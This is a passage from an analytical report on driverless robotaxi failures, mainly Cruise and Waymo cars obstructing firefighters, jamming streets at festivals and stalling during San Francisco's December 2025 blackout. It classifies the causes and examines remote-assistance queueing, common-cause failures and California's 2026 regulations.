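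Nicholson and colleagues wrote that the city asked the companies to improve their cars' perception of tape, cones and wires. Better perception would have helped on Clay Street, but perhaps not on Anza Street in June 2022. The car there stopped at the hoses before driving over them, so it had presumably detected something and then treated it as passable.

According to the city's slides, human drivers who misjudge a scene get corrected in a second or two by a wave or a shout, while a firefighter's message to a driverless car may go through customer service and a remote adviser. In February 2023, a Waymo was creeping towards a hose at a fire in the Sunset District. A police officer shouted at it and lit a road flare in front of it, but it still did not stop, according to Mission Local. Officers eventually got it into park in the middle of the junction.

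A gap that is normal in a traffic queue can also be too short at a fire. Crews pull ladders out of the back of a ladder truck, so they need clear road behind it. In two reports from August 2023, Cruise cars stopped about ten feet and six feet behind ladder trucks, too close for the crews to have got the ladders out. Neither crew needed them, because one call was a building alarm and the other an overheated dryer.

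Detecting the emergency lights could make matters worse. A car that stops for flashing lights will wait until they go away, but a parked fire engine keeps its lights on. In five of the San Francisco Fire Department's reports from June to August 2023, crews or police switched off their warning lights to get a car moving. In one of these cases, at a crash scene, an officer also moved the patrol car that was protecting the people working there. In another, the car stayed where it was even after the crew turned the lights off.

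### Two failures compared

The two Cruise cars on Clay Street missed something that was there. A few months later, a Cruise car on Post Street seems to have done roughly what its designers intended, but in a very bad place to do so.

At about 3.50 a.m. on 14 July 2023, Truck 5 approached a fully occupied apartment building with fire coming out of a top-floor window. A Cruise car was stopped in the middle of the street with its hazard lights flashing, blocking both positions from which the truck could have raised its aerial ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, gave up on the ladder and moved the truck across the street from the fire. The car drove off once the truck was out of its way.

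| Question | Clay Street, 21 March 2023 | Post Street, 14 July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did anyone name the condition? | Emergency closures yes; high wind and fallen wires no | Yes, emergency closures |
| 2. Did anyone write down what to do? | Yes: stay out of a closed road | Only in general terms: yield, and stop somewhere safe |
| 3. Did the car detect the condition? | Apparently not | Probably, since its hazard lights were on |
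| 4. Did it choose the required action? | It could not, if it missed the closure | Arguably yes: it stopped |
| 5. Did the support hold? | Staff came after the cars had caught the wire | The crew had no time to ask for help |
| Likely cause | Perception failure | Missing behaviour requirement |

The Clay Street incident was fairly clearly a perception failure. Two cars drove through two lines of tape, and neither reacted to a heavy wire dragging across its roof. The software may have detected the tape and mistaken it for litter, but that would still be a perception failure. It would be a policy failure only if the software had recognised that the road was closed and driven on. The fleet-wide warning in Cruise's safety plan doesn't help if the first car fails to notice the closure.

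The specification had a gap here too, because Cruise's list of excluded weather didn't mention wind. A wind limit could have kept both cars off the road that evening, but it wouldn't have made them better at recognising tape.

The Post Street case is more debatable, because California requires drivers to yield to an approaching emergency vehicle and the car arguably broke that rule. But the car had stopped, which is a normal way of yielding. It left as soon as the truck had moved, which suggests that it was waiting for the truck to pass while the truck's driver was waiting for it to move. The missing requirement seems to have been to keep clear of the space in front of a burning building, or to leave it if a ladder truck arrives. Cruise may have had such a requirement internally, but its public documents contain nothing that specific.

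### When a safe stop closes the road

Under the current regulations in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a car stops in a minimal risk condition "in order to reduce the risk of a crash". The Post Street car had arguably reached that condition, since it was stationary with its lights flashing and nothing was about to hit it, but it was in the space the ladder truck needed.

Some bad stopping places are easier to deal with because the law lists them. California forbids stopping in a junction, on a crosswalk or within 15 feet of a fire station driveway. Developers can't map in advance the space a ladder truck will need at a fire, but they can map every fire station, so they could have anticipated the rule that Waymo cars broke when they blocked Engine 2 inside its station.

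Cars that keep moving can also cause problems. On 26 April 2023 an officer waved at a Cruise car that had stopped 10 to 15 feet behind an engine, hoping it would go around. It moved forward to within six feet, close to a hose, which made things worse. The officer wrote that these cars lurched unexpectedly and that crews could not safely work near one. Other crews put wooden blocks under the tyres. In June a Waymo drove over its block, made a U-turn and drove away.

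Remote staff often could not resolve the situation. On 25 April a ladder truck's officer asked for a Waymo car to pull into a driveway, and a Waymo operator replied "yes, I understand". The car did not move, so the truck backed out and took another street. On 30 May a Waymo representative said that only a person on the scene could move a car, but the car then reversed down the block and turned round by itself. Nicholson and colleagues told the CPUC that both companies, in their review of sample incidents, had found errors by remote advisers. Remote support was therefore part of the cause in at least some cases.

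The quickest remedy may be to let firefighters drive the car away. In late April a Waymo representative refused to allow this. By 5 August, a crew at a burning car outside the Legion of Honor museum was able to get into a Waymo that had stopped between the fire and the engine, switch it to manual and move it. Waymo's own staff took 25 minutes to respond. Moving the car still took firefighters away from the fire. Nicholson objected to such diversions when she said, in remarks broadcast by KALW (2023), that it was "not our job to babysit their vehicles".

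### The companies' reply

Waymo responded to the CPUC mainly by pointing to its training for first responders. By August 2023 it had trained about 2,500 of them, including more than 900 in San Francisco's police and fire departments, and had scheduled over 40 more sessions. The sessions covered how its cars react to lights and sirens, how to cut the power and how to reach the company. Waymo also offered a dedicated phone line and a QR code for contacting its staff. Cruise had held in-person sessions and made training videos.

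City officials replied that the sessions did not address current problems, that separate training from each company was a burden, and that the cars were what needed better training. Their objection was reasonable, because teaching a firefighter to deal with a stopped robotaxi reduces the delay without preventing the stop. Cruise's assurance that its cars recognise lights and sirens also failed to address many of the reports, in which the car had evidently noticed the emergency vehicle but then responded badly.

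Cruise also pointed to the more than 3 million miles its cars had driven without a driver, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise, Waymo Face Pivotal Vote in San Francisco*. If Cruise had caused all 55 of the reported incidents, that would be roughly one for every 55,000 miles. The true rate could be higher or lower, because Waymo caused some of the incidents, some of Cruise's miles were in other cities, and crews did not report every incident.

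The companies were probably right that most trips went nowhere near an emergency, but the relevant figure for a fire department is the share of emergency responses that a driverless car disrupts, and nobody published it. City officials noted that a fire can double in size in a minute. A two-minute delay that would be trivial on an ordinary trip may matter a great deal at a fire.

### Emergency scenes in 2025 and 2026

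Cruise left the robotaxi business, but the incidents continued with Waymo. In late 2025, bystander video showed a Waymo car with passengers driving through a police stop in downtown Los Angeles while a suspect lay on the ground. That December, stalled cars got in the way of responders during the San Francisco blackout. The CPUC asked companies and city agencies, including SFMTA (2026), how the stoppages had affected police and fire services.

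*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a 2026 CNN investigation, which found that Waymo's cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving but create new problems, including disrupted emergency responses. A car that rarely crashes can still stop in front of an ambulance, which crash statistics will not record.

After robotaxis blocked first responders in Texas, the state introduced rules requiring companies to hold a licence and prepare emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Moon (2026) reported in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* that in July 2026 NHTSA announced it had identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from the companies. California already had more detailed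 rules in force by then.

### California's rules from July 2026

California legislators passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024, creating the emergency geofencing message. Dispatchers, police officers and firefighters can send one to tell a company to get its cars out of an area, or keep them out, because of an emergency. They can identify the place by street address, junction or coordinates, according to the law's text on FindLaw.

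The California DMV announced the detailed regulations on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*). Companies must now answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. They must also support responder training and supply instructions for removing a car from the road (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

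The geofencing rule gives a company two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an emergency area, according to an amended version of the bill, LegiScan's *CA AB1777*. It does not set a deadline for the cars to be gone, although KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* describes it as two minutes to clear vehicles from an emergency zone. The DMV's definition likewise requires the company to "issue direction to its fleet". The agency adopted this wording after commenters objected that its draft went further than the law, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. A company could therefore meet the deadline and still have a car stuck between two fire engines ten minutes later.

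Since 1 July, police can also issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to respond. In 2023 SFMTA complained that California gave officers no way to cite a driverless car for a moving violation, whereas a human driver who fails to yield to a fire engine faces a $490 fine and a point on their licence. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations*) that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, but he saw some merit in the argument that counting violations could be enough to change a company's behaviour.

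The new rules would have helped in some of the 2023 cases. Engine 41 had closed Clay Street before the Cruise cars arrived, so a dispatcher could have sent a message with the address. The cars would have had to avoid the block whether or not they could recognise caution tape. In effect, a geofencing message temporarily excludes an area from the operational design domain while the fleet is on the road, without engineers having to foresee the condition that makes this necessary.

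The rules would probably have made no difference on Post Street. The car was already there when the truck arrived, and the crew waited 30 seconds in total, the same time the rules now allow a company to answer the phone.

Geofencing also works better for a fixed address than for a moving police operation. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers held back traffic on the I-280 freeway while a crew cleared debris. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars, hesitated, and fell back into line after the officers closed the gap. Two weeks later, Waymo recalled its cars over closed freeway lanes and junctions under manual control, Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

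## August 2023: a festival traffic jam and a car in wet concrete

Cruise had two failures besides its collision with a fire engine within a week of the CPUC's vote on 10 August 2023. About ten of its cars stopped together in North Beach, a San Francisco district of bars and narrow streets, and another car sank into fresh concrete. The North Beach failure involved a group of cars, whereas fire crews had mostly dealt with one robotaxi at a time.

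The vote probably had little to do with the jam. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC’s Expanded Service* (2023), Cruise could already carry paying passengers without a driver in parts of the city from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. It could also give free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour.

### The stall in North Beach

At about 11 p.m. on Friday 11 August, as many as ten Cruise cars blocked Vallejo Street and Grant Avenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco’s North Beach streets clogged as long line of Cruise robotaxis* (2023). Human drivers were stuck behind and between them, and nobody knew how to move the empty cars. Witnesses said the cars stood with their lights flashing for 15 minutes, then drove on. InsideEVs' *Cruise AV Robotaxis Block SF Street, Connectivity Issues Blamed* puts the delay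 at about 20 minutes.

Aaron Peskin, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, who represented North Beach, texted a Cruise manager at 11.01 p.m. She replied more than nine hours later that, as she understood it, the Outside Lands music festival had affected the mobile network and the remote advisers' ability to route cars.

The festival was in Golden Gate Park, four miles away according to the Los Angeles Times. Critics cited in Popular Science's *Cruise’s self-driving taxis are causing chaos in San Francisco* said about six. The park is roughly three miles long, which may explain the difference. Either distance casts doubt on Cruise's explanation, because a phone in a city normally connects to a much closer antenna. People in the park and cars in North Beach could still have shared equipment deeper in the network, or competed for the same remote advisers. InsideEVs reports that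 San Francisco police did confirm that the festival crowd had caused connection problems.

Five days later Cruise changed its account. It told KTVU (*Outside Lands not to blame*, 2023) that a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which had stopped to wait for a remote adviser. More pedestrians got in its way, while other Cruise cars that were picking up or dropping off riders queued behind it. Limited bandwidth slowed the advisers' guidance to several cars.

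Cruise's new version gave a different cause for the jam, but in both versions the cars waited for advice that came late. Peskin likewise told KTVU that however the cars got stuck, the remote staff could not reach them in time. Waymo's cars kept working that night, as Peskin noted in Government Technology's *S.F.’s Self-Driving Car Wars Intensify After Cruise Meltdown*, and a pedestrian's role in starting the jam would explain why one street still jammed. It also suited Cruise to blame a stranger rather than its own system, and the company published no log that could be used to check its account.

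### What the cars needed the network for

A robotaxi's driving software runs on board, so the car can steer and brake without a phone signal. The car does need a signal to consult a remote adviser, and the company needs one to redirect the car. Cruise told KTVU that a car with network trouble would try to pull off the road, and could also keep driving without remote support.

Cruise had given NHTSA a more careful account in a letter it sent with General Motors that March, which San Francisco (2023) quotes in its application for the CPUC to rehear the case. The letter was about Cruise's planned purpose-built robotaxi, which would carry SIM cards from all three major carriers. In an outage, the companies wrote, the car would keep driving up to a limit (redacted in the public copy), "barring a need for a Customer Support or Remote Assistance call". The city inferred that if the network was to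 blame in North Beach, some or all of the ten cars must have needed such a call.

That exception seems more important than the rule. A car that can drive for an hour on a quiet street without advice or a network connection may need advice within seconds when people are leaning on its bonnet. Philip Koopman, the engineer who later commented on California's traffic citations, said in KTVU's *Robotaxis under fire for stopping dead in San Francisco* that these cars will eventually have to operate safely without a connection, because connections will always break.

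### How separate cars become one failure

Engineers call this a common-cause failure: several machines that look independent rely on the same thing, and stop together when it fails. Suppose each of n cars has a probability p of getting stuck for reasons of its own during some hour, and a shared fault that stops all of them has probability q. The chance that they all get stuck is then

P(all stuck) = q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

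If each of ten cars has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on its own (p), and a shared fault that would stop them all has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring (q), the chance of losing all ten is about 1 in 1,000 (these figures are invented). Without the shared fault, it would be 1 in 10²⁰. Making each car more reliable reduces only the chance that all ten fail independently, which was already negligible.

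For the same reason, extra SIM cards help less than they appear to. They protect well against one broken mast, and if each of three carriers failed independently 1 per cent of the time, all three would fail together one millionth of the time. But festival-goers use all three carriers, so the same crowd can slow every network at once.

The cars in North Beach shared a network, a group of Cruise advisers, and a narrow street where each stopped car trapped the next. If data lag stretches a one-minute request to four minutes, the same advisers can clear only a quarter as many requests, just as the queue is growing.

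SFist (2023) quotes a social media user who heard on a radio scanner that all of Cruise's agents were occupied and North Beach would have to wait. This is hearsay, but Cruise did say that its field teams had to move several cars near the park. *Autonomous cars are free to roll in San Francisco* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that a police officer in the same area drove one stalled Cruise car out of the way but could not get control of the others, and the street had to close.

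Many cars can fail together even without a crowd. On 28 June 2022 nearly 60 Cruise cars lost contact with the company's servers, according to *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive*, which summarises reporting by Wired. Cruise's cars had lost contact at least four times since May. By September 2023 San Francisco had more than 40 reports of incidents involving several Cruise cars, over half of them from August. The city admitted it could not tell whether the August increase came from the technology, too few remote advisers or more driving.

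### Peskin's warning

Within days, Peskin warned that if phones failed in a power cut or a natural disaster, the cars could congest the streets "at the precise time when we would be needing to deploy emergency apparatus". He had in mind Lahaina, the Hawaiian town that a wildfire had destroyed that week. He told the San Francisco Chronicle, in the article that Government Technology republished, that after an earthquake the cars would be "sitting like bricks on your street".

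His argument is stronger than the formula above, which treats the shared fault as unrelated to how much help the cars need. A disaster breaks the network and also fills the streets with obstacles, so cars need more help just when less is available. In its rehearing application, San Francisco added that several large events can fall on the same day, and asked the CPUC to consider hundreds or thousands of disabled cars during an evacuation.

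Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, thought critics exaggerated the harm, which he described as "a 15-minute traffic delay" against a large and measurable public benefit. That is probably fair for most drivers in North Beach. But the city's transport agencies had already pointed to knock-on delays in their August motion, San Francisco (2023), which cited a study finding that a 15-minute delay in the Market Street subway causes two and a half hours of further delay across the system. Vogt was also addressing only the jam that happened, whereas Peskin was describing a larger one. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that a power outage in December 2025 did knock out both traffic signals and mobile networks, and that stalled Waymo cars blocked traffic.

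### The car in wet concrete

On Tuesday 15 August 2023 an empty Cruise car entered a construction site on Golden Gate Avenue, between Fillmore and Steiner streets. It went only a short way before its front wheels sank into wet concrete (Mihalascu, 2023, *Cruise AV Robotaxi Gets Stuck In Wet Concrete In San Francisco*). Rachel Gordon, a spokeswoman for the city's public works department, said that cones marked off the site and that workers with flags stood at each end of the block (Business Insider, 2023). She also said that Cruise would pay to repave that part of the road (Autoblog, 2023).

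Paul Harvey, a resident who photographed the car, said, "It thinks it's a road". He was quite likely right, and the reason lies in the car's sensors.

Lidar measures the shape of a surface, and freshly leveled concrete has the same shape as a good road. Lidar also records how much light returns from each point. A smooth wet surface acts partly as a mirror and, at a shallow angle, reflects much of the pulse forward, away from the car, so the returns from that patch are weak or missing. A rain-soaked street can produce the same pattern, and a car that stopped for every such patch would be of little use in a rainy winter.

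Cameras also record colour, gloss and texture. Fresh concrete tends to be darker and shinier than old concrete, with no tyre marks or lane lines and perhaps a wooden form along the edge. A network trained on enough labelled pictures could learn to recognise it, though ordinary driving provides few of them. No camera or lidar measures whether a surface will bear a car's weight. The car could detect a soft surface when a wheel slipped or sank, but by then it would be stuck.

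People can't judge the firmness of concrete from a car either. They stay off it because they see the cones, the workers and the mixer parked alongside. No public list had an entry for fresh concrete, but excluding it would not have helped a car that mistook it for road.

The work zone around the concrete was an ordinary condition that the published lists covered. California law requires drivers to obey flaggers and the cones and signs that control traffic at roadworks, so the car should have stopped before it reached the wet concrete.

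San Francisco told the CPUC that Cruise cars had already driven into street work zones on 17 May and 5 June 2023, stopping only when a flagger stepped in front of them. After leaving the site in May, the car went round the block and came back twice more, despite the fleet-wide warnings described in Cruise's safety plan. Its software evidently treated the flagger as a person to avoid hitting, but apparently not as someone closing the road.

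The later incident, in which the car drove into wet concrete, looks like the same fault, though the layout on Golden Gate Avenue could change that interpretation slightly. If the flaggers were letting traffic through beside the fresh slab, the car may have correctly detected that it could proceed but chosen the wrong side of the cones. If they had closed the block, it failed to respond to both the flaggers and the cones.

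### Later jams in crowds

A month after North Beach, roughly 20 Cruise cars jammed San Gabriel Street in Austin, Texas, according to InsideEVs' *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Causes Gridlock On Austin Street*. Some had turned round and ended up facing each other. Cruise blamed high demand and a detour rather than the phone network, according to Electrek's *Cruise’s robotaxis created a traffic jam in Austin, here’s what went wrong* (2023). The demand had drawn cars to a crowded area with few routes north or south, and the detour sent more of them down the same street. One car got stuck in a junction halfway through a turn and blocked three directions. Cruise could not reroute the rest fast enough.

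The company's own dispatching had therefore helped to create the congestion its cars got stuck in. An operational design domain defines where a car may drive, but doesn't limit how many of the operator's cars may be there at once. The operator could easily enforce a limit on cars per street because it knows where all its cars are. Cruise instead proposed a larger domain, which it said would spread the cars out. That may well have been true, but operators do not usually respond to a failure by widening the conditions in which their cars may drive.

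The largest later jam at a public event happened on 4 July 2026, when San Francisco launched fireworks from the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, the parkland beside the bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power, and some sat idle so long that tow trucks had to remove them. Many people nearby lost phone service.

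Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications can't get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants can't free 100 cars at once anyway. Empty batteries made the problem worse. An electric robotaxi powers its sensors and computers even while stopped, so cars that have waited for hours in the same queue may run low together. Remote assistants can't move a car with an empty battery.

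Waymo's share of the blame is uncertain. The company said that extreme congestion had disrupted "several" cars, and police confirmed only that at least one was blocking traffic, according to KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4*. More than 100,000 people came to the area, the bridge was closed, and the city's plan for dedicated bus lanes on Chestnut Street had fallen through. Human drivers were stuck too, some past 1.30 a.m. Uber wrote to the city blaming Waymo, but Uber is not a neutral source. Mayor Daniel Lurie's letter to the state is more definite, describing driverless cars immobilised in travel lanes and city shuttle buses trapped in the gridlock, as KQED reports.

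### What operators can do before an event

An operator can load planned road closures into its cars' maps, exclude an area for the evening, or pause the service. Cruise's 2022 safety plan included such temporary restrictions for parades. After the North Beach traffic jam, Cruise said it had fixed the problems and that they hadn't recurred on the festival's other two days, but it didn't say what it had changed.

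Closure maps work only if somebody enters the closures. The city announced the 2026 fireworks on 15 June and the expected street closures within days, but the news apparently didn't reach Waymo, according to Underscore SF, which cites SFGate. The city had also set pick-up and drop-off points for ride-hailing cars in the Presidio. A paving job like the one on Golden Gate Avenue also needs planning, so a closure map could have kept the Cruise car off that block even if the car was no better at detecting wet concrete.

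Exclusion zones are harder to draw. One around Golden Gate Park in 2023 would have missed North Beach, at least four miles away, where many of the riders were going. An operator would have to plan for the event, the journey home and the load on its staff.

Pausing service is the bluntest measure, and whether it helps depends on when it starts. During the blackout of December 2025, Waymo paused on Saturday evening and resumed on Sunday afternoon, according to Fortune (2025), but its cars were already blocking streets when the pause began. Pausing before the roads fill would let empty cars return to their depots. It would also withdraw rides just when a large crowd wants to go home, which both the company and the city would dislike.

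Waymo points out that it has served World Cup matches, the Super Bowl and the NBA All-Star weekend in the area (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). This is evidence that crowds alone don't necessarily cause a robotaxi fleet to fail. But a stadium has fixed gates and a known number of seats, while the fireworks crowd was spread over open parkland and the main road north was shut.

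Lurie asked the state to make operators "prove it before you deploy it". They would have to show through tests and exercises that they can clear disabled cars quickly, reroute the service, and handle unusually heavy traffic, according to EVwire. They would also share live data with local agencies. The mayor can't impose these requirements himself because the state regulates the cars. California's emergency geofencing rule had taken effect three days before the fireworks, but it was written for emergencies, and a traffic jam may not count as one unless it blocks an ambulance.

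### The four cases classified

| Question | North Beach, August 2023 | Wet concrete, August 2023 | Austin, September 2023 | Presidio, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Did anyone name the condition? | Parades yes; a crowd with an overloaded network no | Fresh concrete no; work zones yes, in industry lists | Unknown; Texas did not require a filed domain | No |
| 2. Did anyone write down what to do? | Only for a single car: stop somewhere safe | Yes: obey flaggers and closures | For one car, yes: keep junctions clear | Nothing public for a jam of the fleet's own cars |
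| 3. Did the car detect the condition? | Probably | It apparently missed the closure or misread it | Probably | Probably |
| 4. Did it choose the required action? | Arguably: it stopped and waited | Unclear | The first car probably did not | Unclear |
| 5. Did the support hold? | No: advice came late | No sign that the car asked for help | No: rerouting was too slow | No: some cars needed tow trucks |
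| Likely cause | Fleet support failure, with a missing behaviour requirement | Perception failure, possibly policy failure | Fleet support failure, set off by a policy failure | Fleet support failure |
| Confidence | High on the late advice, low on what started the jam | High that the work zone came first, low on perception or policy | Moderate: it rests on Cruise's account | Moderate: Waymo's share of the jam is disputed |

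The North Beach incident belongs in this report under either of Cruise's explanations. Pedestrians often block cars in nightlife districts, and a car is right to stop for them. But Cruise seems to have had no rule for the cars behind, such as stopping pick-ups on a street where another Cruise car had stood still for two minutes. Cruise's dispatchers could have applied that rule without a working network in every car, by no longer sending riders there.

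Also on 4 July 2026, a Waymo with passengers drove over a lit firework on Taylor Street, across town from the Presidio. Nobody was hurt. This failure differs from the Presidio ones because the phone network and the remote staff probably had nothing to do with it. The software either failed to recognise a burning object on the road or judged it safe to cross, and a passenger's video can't show which.

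## December 2025: a blackout in San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the customers that the utility company PG&E serves there. Traffic lights went dark across whole districts. Waymo cars stopped in front of them with their hazard lights flashing, or stopped partway across the junction. About ten Cruise cars had stalled in North Beach in 2023, whereas 829 Waymo cars drove in the area affected by the blackout at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

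That number comes from Waymo's answers to questions from the CPUC, filed on 30 January 2026 (Waymo, 2026). The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which draws on fire, transit and 911 records. Waymo argued that the blackout called for no new rules and the city argued for several, but the two filings contradict each other on few facts.

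### The day by the clock

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2.20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power; 911 dispatchers start phoning its hotline for first responders |
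| About 5 p.m. | Requests for remote assistance climb far above their usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 5.14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th streets; a stalled Waymo car blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5.32 p.m. | Fire crews set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5.43 p.m. | Dispatchers phone Waymo about a car blocking Grant Avenue; one is still on hold at 5.53 |
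| About 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up parking and recalling cars |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports about stalled cars than at any other time that day |

The outage's start time is less certain than the other details. ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025), a second-hand summary by Thailand's computer emergency team, puts it at about 1.09 p.m., an hour after Waymo first noticed dark traffic signals. Either a small fault before the main outage or a mistake in the summary would explain the difference.

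Waymo says its remote staff kept up for about five hours. The fire crew at the substation might dispute that, but the city's records also show that the worst problems came in the evening. The cars had been crossing intersections with dark signals since lunchtime, so the dark signals alone can't explain the failure.

### 1,593 stoppages by at most 829 cars

The CPUC counts a stoppage event when a driverless car stops for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

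Several accounts reported the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and the county's transport planning agency, SFCTA, made the same mistake in its summary of a public hearing. Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios, and 829 of them entered the area. Those cars averaged just under two stops each, though some may have had none and others five or six. A Waymo spokesperson pointed this out to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site.

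The number is also imprecise as a count of stops. Waymo notes that it includes cars held up by congestion or waiting behind another stationary vehicle, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. This is partly fair, but a car waiting behind a stopped Waymo was still held up by the first car's stop. The count also doesn't distinguish a two-minute stop from a forty-minute one. Waymo gives the durations and locations to the CPUC in confidence, so the city can't see them.

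More than 96 per cent of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, as many as 64 cars by the city's calculation. Waymo told KQED of 62 retrievals by its own roadside crews or tow trucks, and of two cars that first responders moved. SFCTA gives a total of at least 63. Some of these cars had already parked out of the way of traffic. The city documented at least four incidents in which its responders moved cars, while Waymo knew of two.

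In its blog post a few days after the blackout, Waymo instead emphasised that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. This figure presumably counts every crossing, so a busy junction is included many times. It is good evidence that the cars could recognise a dark signal and get past it, but 1,593 stops against 7,000 crossings is about 23 stops for every 100 crossings. Even if half of those stops had other causes, the remaining rate would be poor for a human driver.

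The city's tally is much smaller because most people don't report a two-minute stop. SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of them involved more than one car. In seven, a stalled Waymo blocked a bus or tram, in one case for 41 minutes. Transit controllers told the agency about other cases that staff hadn't recorded because they had more urgent work.

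Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative Jack Stoddard refused to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline at a CPUC conference on 9 January, citing trade secrets. Three days later the judge in the case issued a ruling on the unanswered questions. Waymo then released the total voluntarily, but said it was not giving up its claim to confidentiality for similar data in future.

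### Why a car asked before crossing

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes first sends a request to remote assistance to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go. When it does, it waits at the junction until an agent replies.

This confirmation check addresses a reasonable doubt about why the car's cameras see no light where its map shows a traffic light. The whole junction may have lost power, in which case most drivers on the other roads will slow down and take turns. But a single lamp may have failed while the cross street still has a green light, and drivers there will come through at full speed. Glare or a tall lorry can also hide a working signal. A person looking at the camera images can often tell these cases apart quickly.

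Waymo introduced the check during its early deployment, "out of an abundance of caution", and found that it worked in smaller outages. Almost anyone designing a cautious system would have included it, because with a few dozen cars and one junction where the signals have failed, the check takes an agent a little time and may prevent a serious crash.

In a blackout that covers a third of the city, an agent asked whether a signal is dead will nearly always answer yes. A human taxi driver who had passed ten dead lights would expect the next one to be dead too. Waymo had its agents' earlier confirmations, but its cars kept requesting new ones for individual junctions, so the agents spent their time on answers that the company could have inferred from the earlier ones.

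### The queue in numbers

Suppose c agents are free to deal with the blackout and each request takes s minutes. Together they can answer c/s requests a minute. If requests arrive at a rate of λ a minute and λ is below c/s, cars wait only briefly. If λ is higher, the backlog grows by the difference every minute, so that after t minutes

B(t) = (λ − c/s) × t

and a car that joins the queue at that point waits B(t) × s/c minutes.

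Waymo had about 70 agents on duty across all its cities in February 2026, but it hasn't published how many were on duty on 20 December, how long a request took or how many requests arrived. If all 7,000 crossings happened between noon and the suspension at 5.55 p.m., the cars averaged about 20 dark signals a minute.

The other figures here are invented. If ordinary requests from the rest of the fleet occupy 50 of the 70 agents, 20 are left for the blackout. If each request takes two minutes, those 20 can answer 10 requests a minute.

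| Situation (invented figures) | Requests a minute | Minutes per request | Queue after 55 minutes | Wait for the last car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few blocks lose power | 1 | 2 | Next to none | Next to none |
| A third of the city, afternoon | 8 | 2 | Next to none | Short |
| A third of the city, evening | 12 | 2 | 110 cars | 11 minutes |
| The same evening, with slower answers | 12 | 3 | About 290 cars | 44 minutes |

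Requests rise by only half between the second and third rows, but the system goes from keeping up to failing. This fits Waymo's description of hours of normal service followed by a rapid collapse. The 55 minutes in the table is the time from the surge at about 5 p.m. to the suspension.

Waymo hasn't explained why the surge came at 5 p.m. The sun had just set, and with the street lamps out, the junctions were dark. Axios reports that a rideshare driver stuck behind a stalled Waymo told the CPUC about heavy rain. It was also a Saturday evening just before Christmas, so demand for rides was probably rising. Any of these could have increased the number of requests or the time each took to answer. Years earlier Waymo had listed power outages as a lighting problem, and darkness may have contributed to the failures here.

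A real queue would differ from the formula in two ways. Cars already waiting at a signal send no new requests, so the queue grows more slowly as more of the fleet gets stuck. But stuck cars also block lanes and make the junction harder for the next car to navigate, which creates more work. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith's post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause worse delays than the shortage of agents alone. Smith had seen pictures of Waymo cars blocking other Waymo cars. If five cars are jammed behind a sixth, agents need to answer the sixth first, but a system that treats each car separately may not give it priority.

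The formula may also explain why the city's worst hours came after Waymo had suspended rides. Cars still had to cross dark signals to drop off passengers and return to base. If the suspension cut requests from 12 a minute back to 8, the agents would clear two cars a minute from the queue of 110 and finish at 6.50 p.m. If Waymo had suspended service at 5.10, the queue would have been 20 cars long, and the agents would have cleared it by 5.20.

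### Why the staffing looked sufficient

On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons. A car in Phoenix meets a badly parked van while a car in Atlanta meets a fallen branch. When requests are independent like this, the number of busy agents typically varies from its average by about the square root of that average. For an average of 50 busy agents, the variation is about 7, so a staff of 70 would be too small well under 1 per cent of the time. Someone planning shifts from months of ordinary records would probably have thought 70 was more than enough.

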